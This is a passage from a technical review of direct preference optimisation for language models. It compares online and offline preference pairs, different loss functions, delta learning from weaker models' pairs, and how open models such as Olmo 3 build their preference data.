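Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of who wrote the responses. They replaced the old pairs with pairs of summaries from the supervised model and had GPT-4o label them. Ordinary DPO on these pairs did about as well as DPO on new pairs that a reward model had labelled. Having the starting model write the responses was apparently enough to remove the gap. However, GPT-4o also judged the results, which may have favoured the learner trained on its labels. A second round, with responses from the DPO-trained learner and labels from the reward model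 rather than GPT-4o, still raised the win rate.

### Generating and verifying

Swamy and colleagues attribute the gain to a generation–verification gap, meaning that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. Like Shi and colleagues, they argue that the learner's task is harder because it must account for what may follow each word. If neural networks tend to need less data to learn simple rules, the reward model will learn a fairly simple rule that fits the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then needs to search only the models that are optimal for some simple rule, while DPO searches all models, most of which correspond to complicated rules.

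Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO would reach the same answer as RLHF if it could restrict its search in this way and the learner could represent the optimum. They know of no practical way to impose the restriction except by training a reward model and optimising against it. On this account, fresh responses help because they transfer the reward model's simpler rule to the learner, even though they contain no new information about the annotators.

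Several results fit this explanation. Separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than learners trained as reward models, although both started from the same network and used the same pairs. They were also better at picking the best of several summaries. Much smaller reward models did this nearly as well as larger ones, which suggests the rule is simple. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the new pairs barely raised the win rate, so the gain doesn't seem to come from more data.

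The explanation also predicts that the gain will vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They limited summaries to two words, so the learner had almost nothing to plan. A round of online DPO then added at most about one point to the win rate of an offline DPO learner.
- They replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many words of a human reference summary appear in the learner's summary in the same order. To apply this rule, the reward model would have to know each reference summary, and anything that knew the reference could simply write it out. Online DPO gave no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO improved the score slightly.

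Both results match the prediction but have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement. Under ROUGE-L, the reward model doesn't have access to the reference summary, so its scores may be inaccurate, and training on inaccurate scores wouldn't help even if judging summaries were easier than writing them. A better test would use a task with an accurate reward model, plenty of room for improvement and no generation–verification gap.

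### An explanation from DPO's gradients

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, look for the cause in the DPO loss itself. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the learner's probabilities for the winner and the loser. The ratio of the loss's gradients is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} / \partial \pi_l}{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} / \partial \pi_w} = -\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}$$

If the winner has a probability of 0.20 and the loser 0.02, the loss is ten times as sensitive to the loser's probability. As $\pi_l$ approaches zero with $\beta$ below 1, the loser's gradient grows without limit and the winner's vanishes. DPO then mostly suppresses losers, and winners that share words with them become less likely too. This takes longer when the learner generated the loser, because the loser then starts with a higher probability.

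The imbalance in DPO's gradients depends on which variable the loss is differentiated with respect to. With respect to log-probabilities, the gradients for the winner and the loser are equal and opposite. Yan and colleagues contrast DPO with reward models, whose gradients are balanced, but they differentiate with respect to probabilities for DPO and scores for reward models. DPO's gradients are just as balanced with respect to its implicit rewards. The formula therefore isn't evidence of a defect specific to DPO, although the probabilities do fall.

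Their simulation gives better evidence. A small network chooses among ten responses. On-policy responses start with a probability of 0.12 each, and off-policy responses with 0.02. When both responses in each pair are on-policy, the probability of the best response peaks at about 0.6, and little probability goes to responses outside the data. Since the simulated responses have no wording or style, this comparison changes only how likely the learner is to write them.

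Yan and colleagues then trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics. For on-policy pairs, the learner wrote eight solutions to each problem and GPT-4 picked the best and worst. Off-policy winners were the dataset's own solutions, and off-policy losers came from Qwen1.5-7B, an older model. The table shows the percentage of test answers to which GPT-4 gave full marks:

| Winner from | Loser from | 13B | 33B |
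| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No preference training | – | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Learner | Learner | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Dataset | Learner | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Learner | Qwen | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Dataset | Qwen | 26.8 | 46.6 |

The difference between fully on-policy and fully off-policy pairs is 10 points for the smaller, 13B model. It is less than a point for the larger model, which improves after training on either kind of pair. The study's conclusion that off-policy data weaken DPO therefore relies mainly on the 13B results. The pairs also differ in quality and style. A human solution may skip steps that GPT-4 rewards, and a weak model's mistakes may be too obvious to teach the learner much.

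They also changed the loss by giving the losing response its own, smaller $\beta$ to slow the fall in its probability. This version beat DPO and IPO on the mathematics benchmarks. In a poetry task, lowering this $\beta$ below about 0.08 no longer helped consistently.

### Different losses on the same responses

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, include both remedies in one bound. Up to constants, when the learner's average loss exceeds the minimum by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its distance from the best model for that loss satisfies

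$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big] \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{C\,\varepsilon}{c}}$$

The bound depends on the responses through the coverage coefficient $C$ and on the loss through its curvature $c$, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the learner moves away from the optimum. Halving $C$ improves the bound as much as doubling $c$, so a better loss can partly compensate for poor responses. The bound assumes realizability, and it can't rank two losses by itself because $\varepsilon$ is on a different scale for each.

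DPO's logistic loss flattens as the gap between the winning and losing responses grows, while IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. Agarwal and colleagues compared them on the same Reddit summaries with a 770-million-parameter T5 model, tuning $\beta$ for each. By the end of training, the average gap in log-probability had reached 73 under the logistic loss, where its curvature was 0.00066. Under the squared loss, the gap was 4.7 and the curvature 2.0. The logistic learner's win rate peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the squared-loss learner stayed near its peak. The loss matters in long runs, but stopping DPO training early would remove much of the squared loss's advantage.

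They also removed the reference model from each loss. Removing it from the logistic loss gives Yun and colleagues' preference likelihood without the KL penalty. Judges slightly preferred this version to DPO early in training and strongly preferred DPO after about 5,000 steps, but by then both learners had deteriorated badly. With the squared loss, keeping the reference model was consistently better. On these data, changing what a label implies about the target didn't prevent the collapse.

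### Equal tuning

A new loss can appear better than the baseline because its inventors tuned it more carefully. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight losses on fixed pairs. They began every run with the same supervised stage and searched at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each loss.

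The training procedure mattered a great deal. ORPO normally combines supervised and preference training in one stage, and in that form it scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 23.4% for DPO. With a separate supervised stage followed by training on ORPO's preference term alone, it scored 24.1%. Another one-stage method, ASFT, originally had no $\beta$. Adding and tuning one raised its win rate on Reddit summaries by 43.4 points.

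After tuning, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model won between 90.2% and 92.6% of the summary comparisons when trained with any one of seven losses, and 87.2% with the eighth, ASFT. There were only 500 test posts, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

The losses did differ when used to train Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the gap between the winner's score and the loser's. The other four are pointwise losses, which push the winner's score up and the loser's down separately. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the pairwise losses scored between 19.0% and 21.5% and the pointwise ones between 13.5% and 17.3%. If the two types were equally good, the pairwise losses would take the top four places by chance once in 70 times. Mistral 7B showed the same split, but the 3-billion-parameter model gave mixed results.

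Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use some of the learner's capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt up or down, which doesn't change their ranking. Such shifts don't affect pairwise losses. This would explain why the difference between the two types is small on easy tasks, where the learner has capacity to spare, and on tasks too hard for either.

The results suggest that many reported improvements over DPO would disappear if all the methods were tuned equally. They concern only fixed datasets and don't cover AuxDPO, WPO or Hybrid-DPO.

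Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, report larger differences between losses. Their method, QRPO, trains on single responses that already have numerical scores. It replaces each score with a quantile $q$, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If ties are rare, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the sum $Z$ that DPO has to cancel is now known exactly:

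$$Z = \beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(q - \beta \log Z - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{2}\right]$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a response at the top should become ten times as probable as under the reference model, and a median one about one-fifteenth as probable. Two responses at the 80th and 90th percentiles should both become more probable, whereas a DPO update would make the worse one less probable.

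Matrenok and colleagues trained models with QRPO, DPO, REBEL and SimPO, using more than 200 settings for each method and varying the model, dataset, hyperparameters and distribution shift. QRPO consistently performed best in chat. On LeetCode programming problems, the starting model passed an average of 20.9% of tests, compared with 22.3% for SimPO, 26.1% for REBEL, 30.2% for DPO and 32.7% for QRPO.

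QRPO's lead over DPO can't be attributed to the loss alone, because QRPO also uses the scores themselves and needs extra responses from the reference model to compute the quantiles. The 8-point gap between DPO and SimPO is stronger evidence that the loss matters, because both are pairwise losses. The two performed similarly in Gorbatovski and colleagues' chat experiments, so conclusions from chat may not extend to code.

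### Varying both in one experiment

A few studies vary the loss and the responses separately within one experiment. Tang and colleagues repeated their comparison with a loss that trains the model only to imitate the winner of each pair. Online training still did better on Reddit summaries and helpfulness, though not on chat data. Training on the online pairs in shuffled order worked about as well as the online run, whereas order had mattered with IPO, which lowers the probability of the losing responses. This fits Yan and colleagues' view that trouble arises when training suppresses responses the learner rarely writes.

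Kim and colleagues' chat results allow a similar comparison. On fixed data, the best and worst of DPO, preference distillation and REBEL were 7.4 points apart. After three rounds of new responses from the learner, the gap was 1.6 points, and every method had improved by more than 1.6 points. However, each round also added labels, which may account for some of the gains and may also have narrowed the gap.

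## Can pairs written by other models work as well?

The coverage argument implies that a learner should learn best from pairs it wrote itself. But developers of several open models train on pairs from other models, and in some experiments such pairs improved a learner that could already write better responses than either one in the pair.

### Learning from weaker models

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that DPO can improve a learner through the difference in quality between two responses, which they call the delta, even if the learner would gain nothing from imitating the better one. In their simplest test, they counted bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct initially wrote 5.9 per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the count to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred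 to one with two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the labels lowered it to 1.1, and using pairs in which both responses had three headings left it at 6.1. The learner picked up which direction was preferred, but nothing in the pairs indicated how far to go.

The main experiment began with the open model Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning. In the original Tülu 3 recipe, strong models answered 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scored the answers, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had one small model write every winner and the next smaller model in the same family write every loser, with no judge. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks:

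| Pairs | Model that wrote the winners | Learner after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 |

Qwen 2.5 3B, the small model whose pairs worked best, scored slightly higher than the learner on average and twice as high on the MATH benchmark, so it wasn't really weaker. The 1.5B model is a better test of whether a weaker model can write useful pairs. It got 66.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, yet its pairs raised the learner's score from 76.0% to 79.8%.

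Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the gap between winner and loser grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Once the winners were as good as the learner's own responses, improving them further didn't make much difference. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the learner worse, and the probabilities of both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that lowering the probability of responses much better than the learner's own suppresses good behaviour.

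### Why the difference can be enough

They explain the effect with a simpler learner, a logistic regression that sorts inputs into two classes. Each classifier is a vector, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the ideal vector $\theta^*$. Two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, label the same inputs, and training pushes the student towards the labels of $\theta_c$ and away from those of $\theta_r$. On average, the student moves in the direction

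$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

If $\theta_c$ is the more accurate teacher, this direction points partly towards $\theta^*$, however inaccurate both teachers are. It also contains the teachers' errors, but with many dimensions these are usually almost at right angles to the student's errors, so a short step improves the student overall. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the theorem guarantees an improvement for at least 90% of teacher pairs in more than 2,000 dimensions.

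The improvement can be very small. If the teachers' errors are unrelated, the student in this example peaks at 80.2%, and with too much training it falls to 57%, below both teachers. If the teachers err in the same direction, most of the error cancels and the student can reach 87%. This may be one advantage of using two models from the same family to write the pairs.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove a result about DPO itself that also accounts for delta learning, although they emphasise the quality of the winners. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of winning responses and $\pi_l$ that of losing ones. If winners and losers are independent of each other for a given prompt, DPO's optimum is

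$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The independence assumption fails for ordinary comparisons, where an annotator picks the winner from the pair. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the formula gives 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31, while the true optimum is 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. But the assumption holds when one model writes every winner and another writes every loser. Authorship then determines the labels, although it still doesn't appear in the DPO loss.

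Suppose the learner gives good advice about eggs 70% of the time, a weaker model 60% and a still weaker one 50%. If the 60% model writes the winners and the 50% model writes the losers, a learner trained to DPO's optimum gives good advice 78% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99% at $\beta = 0.1$. The learner ends up better than either writer because DPO extrapolates the difference between them.

The result reverses if the original learner writes the losers. With the 60% model still writing the winners and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum gives good advice only 3% of the time. If the learner keeps replacing the losers with new responses as it trains, it settles at 61%, close to the model that wrote the winners. Pan and colleagues prove a general version of this. With fixed winners, fresh losers from the learner and a small $\beta$, DPO's gradient is approximately that of

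$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left(-\,\mathbb{E}_{x;\;y \sim \pi_w}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\right)$$

which is supervised fine-tuning on the winners with a KL penalty. In their test on UltraFeedback, this form of online DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and plain fine-tuning on the same winners scored 35.8%. Having the learner write only the losers therefore adds little to imitation, and weak winners are useful only when the losers are weaker still.

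The coverage argument concerns how accurately a learner can recover an annotator's target, so delta learning doesn't refute it. When responses are labeled by model size, there is no annotator, and the optimal learner exaggerates whatever distinguishes the two models' responses, which may include length and style as well as quality. For the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, the size-based labels matched GPT-4o's preferences 80.5% of the time.

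### Reasoning traces

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on long mathematical reasoning, with Nemotron-8B as the learner. One set of pairs contrasted correct and incorrect solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. For another, they labeled every solution from the 7-billion-parameter model s1-7B as better than one from s1-3B, without checking any answers. Both sets improved the learner by similar amounts. Imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions also improved it, but imitating s1-7B's made it worse.

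They then kept s1-3B as the writer of the losers and used progressively stronger models for the winners, up to Nemotron-49B. Mathematics scores hardly changed, but scores on other sciences and coding rose steadily. A judge model also rated how well each step of the reasoning followed from the last on a five-point scale, and the average gap between winners and losers grew from 0.96 to 2.08. Because the losers stayed the same, the gap widened as the winners got stronger, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

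A further test casts some doubt on the delta explanation. Lee and colleagues used only solutions from Nemotron-4B and varied whether the winner and loser had correct final answers. The learner started at about 71.1% on mathematics and reached between 71.9% and 73.0% with every combination, even when the winner was incorrect and the loser was correct. They infer that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. But reversing the labels had removed the gains in Geng and colleagues' experiments, so some of this improvement may come from DPO training on such text, whatever the labels. A run with random labels would help distinguish these explanations.

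Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences between their two responses matched or beat training on all 16,500. The most reliable basis for choosing pairs was the difference in how well each response's steps followed from one another.

### How good must the winner be?

Pan and colleagues started from the same Tülu 3 model as Geng and colleagues but concluded that the quality of the winners matters most. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they collected five responses and ranked them with a reward model. Training on the best response over the worst raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 12.7% to 36.5%. The win rate was still 33.6% when the second-best response replaced the worst as the loser, but only 25.8% when the second-worst replaced the best as the winner.

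Using better preferred responses while keeping a similar gap between preferred and rejected responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points, but widening the gap with identical preferred responses added only 0.8 to 1.4.

These findings conflict less than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Even training on pairs that preferred the second-worst response to the worst doubled the starting model's win rate, as delta learning predicts. Pan and colleagues' datasets always had a clear gap between winner and loser, so they may already have been on the plateau that Geng and colleagues found. The choice of benchmark matters too. When the loser was the worst UltraFeedback response, changing the winner from the second-worst response to the best raised the GSM8K score only from 79.3% to 80.4%. Training on Geng and colleagues' Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs gave 36.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, close to the 36.5% from Pan and colleagues'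 best-over-worst pairs, but it used many more prompts.

Studies disagree about how much more a learner gains when the winning responses are better than its own. Geng and colleagues found little further benefit on average across 11 benchmarks, whereas Pan and colleagues found a substantial one in chat.

Adding some rejected responses from the learner helped more when the preferred responses were good. In that case, using 10% on-policy data raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5% to 39.4%, and using 20% did no better. When the preferred responses were poor, using 10% raised the score only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

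*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to put good responses in the data. It proves that DPO raises the probability of a response that wins more often than the learner predicts, and does not update a response absent from the data. The proof treats responses as separate, but in a real network they share parameters. In the paper's experiment, a response similar to the winner also became more likely. Fisch and colleagues had shown that unseen responses can gain nearly all the probability.

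They also analyse a simplified learner that predicts a single number. For this learner, pairs in which one response is the best of several samples carry more information than ordinary pairs when it is far from the target, but at least a quarter less when it is close. For language models, they replaced the winners in UltraFeedback with the best of the starting model's own responses. The resulting learner beat ordinary DPO slightly more often than not, in 52.7% of comparisons, and in 58.6% after another round with new winners.

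### When the learner's own pairs help more

The value of on-policy pairs also depends on the learner's earlier training. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds each, using either UltraFeedback's responses or the learner's own. The same preference model labelled every pair. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

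| Training pairs | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| UltraFeedback, then UltraFeedback | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| UltraFeedback, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then UltraFeedback | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama 3 always gained more from its own pairs. Zephyr, trained only with supervised fine-tuning, gained more from UltraFeedback at first and then much more from its own responses. The order made a difference of 11 points. Phi-2 did better with other models' pairs throughout, though its scores barely changed.

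Sun and colleagues propose that a learner first needs diverse responses, to learn what the annotator prefers, and later needs good ones. To separate the effect of response quality from that of who wrote the responses, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3. At the start of training, these pairs raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a round on UltraFeedback, they raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback and 12.5 for Zephyr's own (on-policy) pairs. Another good model can therefore provide much of the later advantage of on-policy pairs.

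At the start, however, the Llama 3 pairs did worse even though their responses were better, which doesn't fit the view that the quality of the winning responses matters most. Diversity is one explanation. Another is the delta in quality between the two responses in a pair, because UltraFeedback mixes strong and weak models, while two responses from Llama 3 are probably closer in quality.

One proposed test for when to switch to on-policy pairs uses a preference model to compare the learner's responses with those in the dataset. The developer switches if the learner wins more than half the time. Llama 3 won 62% of these comparisons at the start, Zephyr 40% and Phi-2 23%. After a round of training on UltraFeedback, Zephyr won 66%. The test picked the better source of pairs in eight of nine cases for these models, and also worked for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B, which did better with UltraFeedback.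 The theory behind the test is weaker, because it treats two models as alike if they rank pairs in the same order, even though such models can assign very different probabilities.

On-policy pairs can also make a model worse. When Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with another loss, SLiC-HF, Llama 3 reached 28.9% after a round of training on UltraFeedback, then fell to 12.7% after a round on its own responses.

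### What open models use

The Allen Institute for AI documents its preference data in unusual detail. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) adapts the Tülu 3 recipe, which consists of supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) keeps these three stages but changes which models generate the pairs. In all 200,000 pairs for the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, the preferred response comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. The developers chose this method partly because the older recipe needs a varied pool of models, and few open reasoning models were available.

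In a test on a 7B development model, further supervised fine-tuning on the Qwen3 32B responses lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. This differs from Geng and colleagues' case, where the preferred responses were weak, because Qwen3 32B beat the learner on every benchmark in the comparison. The developers conjecture that imitation failed because the learner had already trained on better examples.

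For the chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, they combined pairs of this kind with pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. They first tried to modernise the older recipe with a better judge and stronger response models. An ablation shows the average score on nine benchmarks:

| Pairs used for DPO | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2's pairs | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and response models | 55.4 |
| The same, always including weaker models | 56.3 |
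| The same, with the worst response as the loser | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen3 pairs together | 60.4 |

Stronger response models brought no gain until the developers made the rejected responses worse. They think almost all the responses had become good, leaving too little contrast. Pan and colleagues' data had plenty of contrast, which may be why worse rejected responses helped them less. Combining the two kinds of pair gave a 2.8-point average gain over the Qwen3 pairs alone, but about 70% of it came from one reasoning benchmark, BigBench-Hard, so the benefit is less general than the averages suggest. The ablation also has no dataset written entirely by the learner, so it doesn't test whether on-policy pairs would have done better.

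Responses from a large and a small model also differ in length. In a fifth of the Qwen3 pairs, the winner was at least 564 tokens longer than the loser. For chat and multi-turn prompts, the developers kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. The filter lowered some benchmark scores after DPO but led to a better model after reinforcement learning. Scores on AlpacaEval and a logic benchmark stopped improving once the dataset reached around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs.

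Olmo 3 does learn from its own responses, but in the reinforcement learning stage, after DPO. On a subset of benchmarks, the 7B reasoning model scored 70.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 72.7 after adding DPO, 71.9 after adding reinforcement learning instead, and 74.1 with both. Each figure comes from one evaluation run. Generating responses takes a lot of compute at this stage. For the 32B reasoning model, 20 machines generated responses while 8 trained the learner.

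Other developers run reinforcement learning before DPO. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the training stages of Apertus 1.5 8B, an open model released in 2026, as supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. So the learner has already trained on its own responses before DPO begins.
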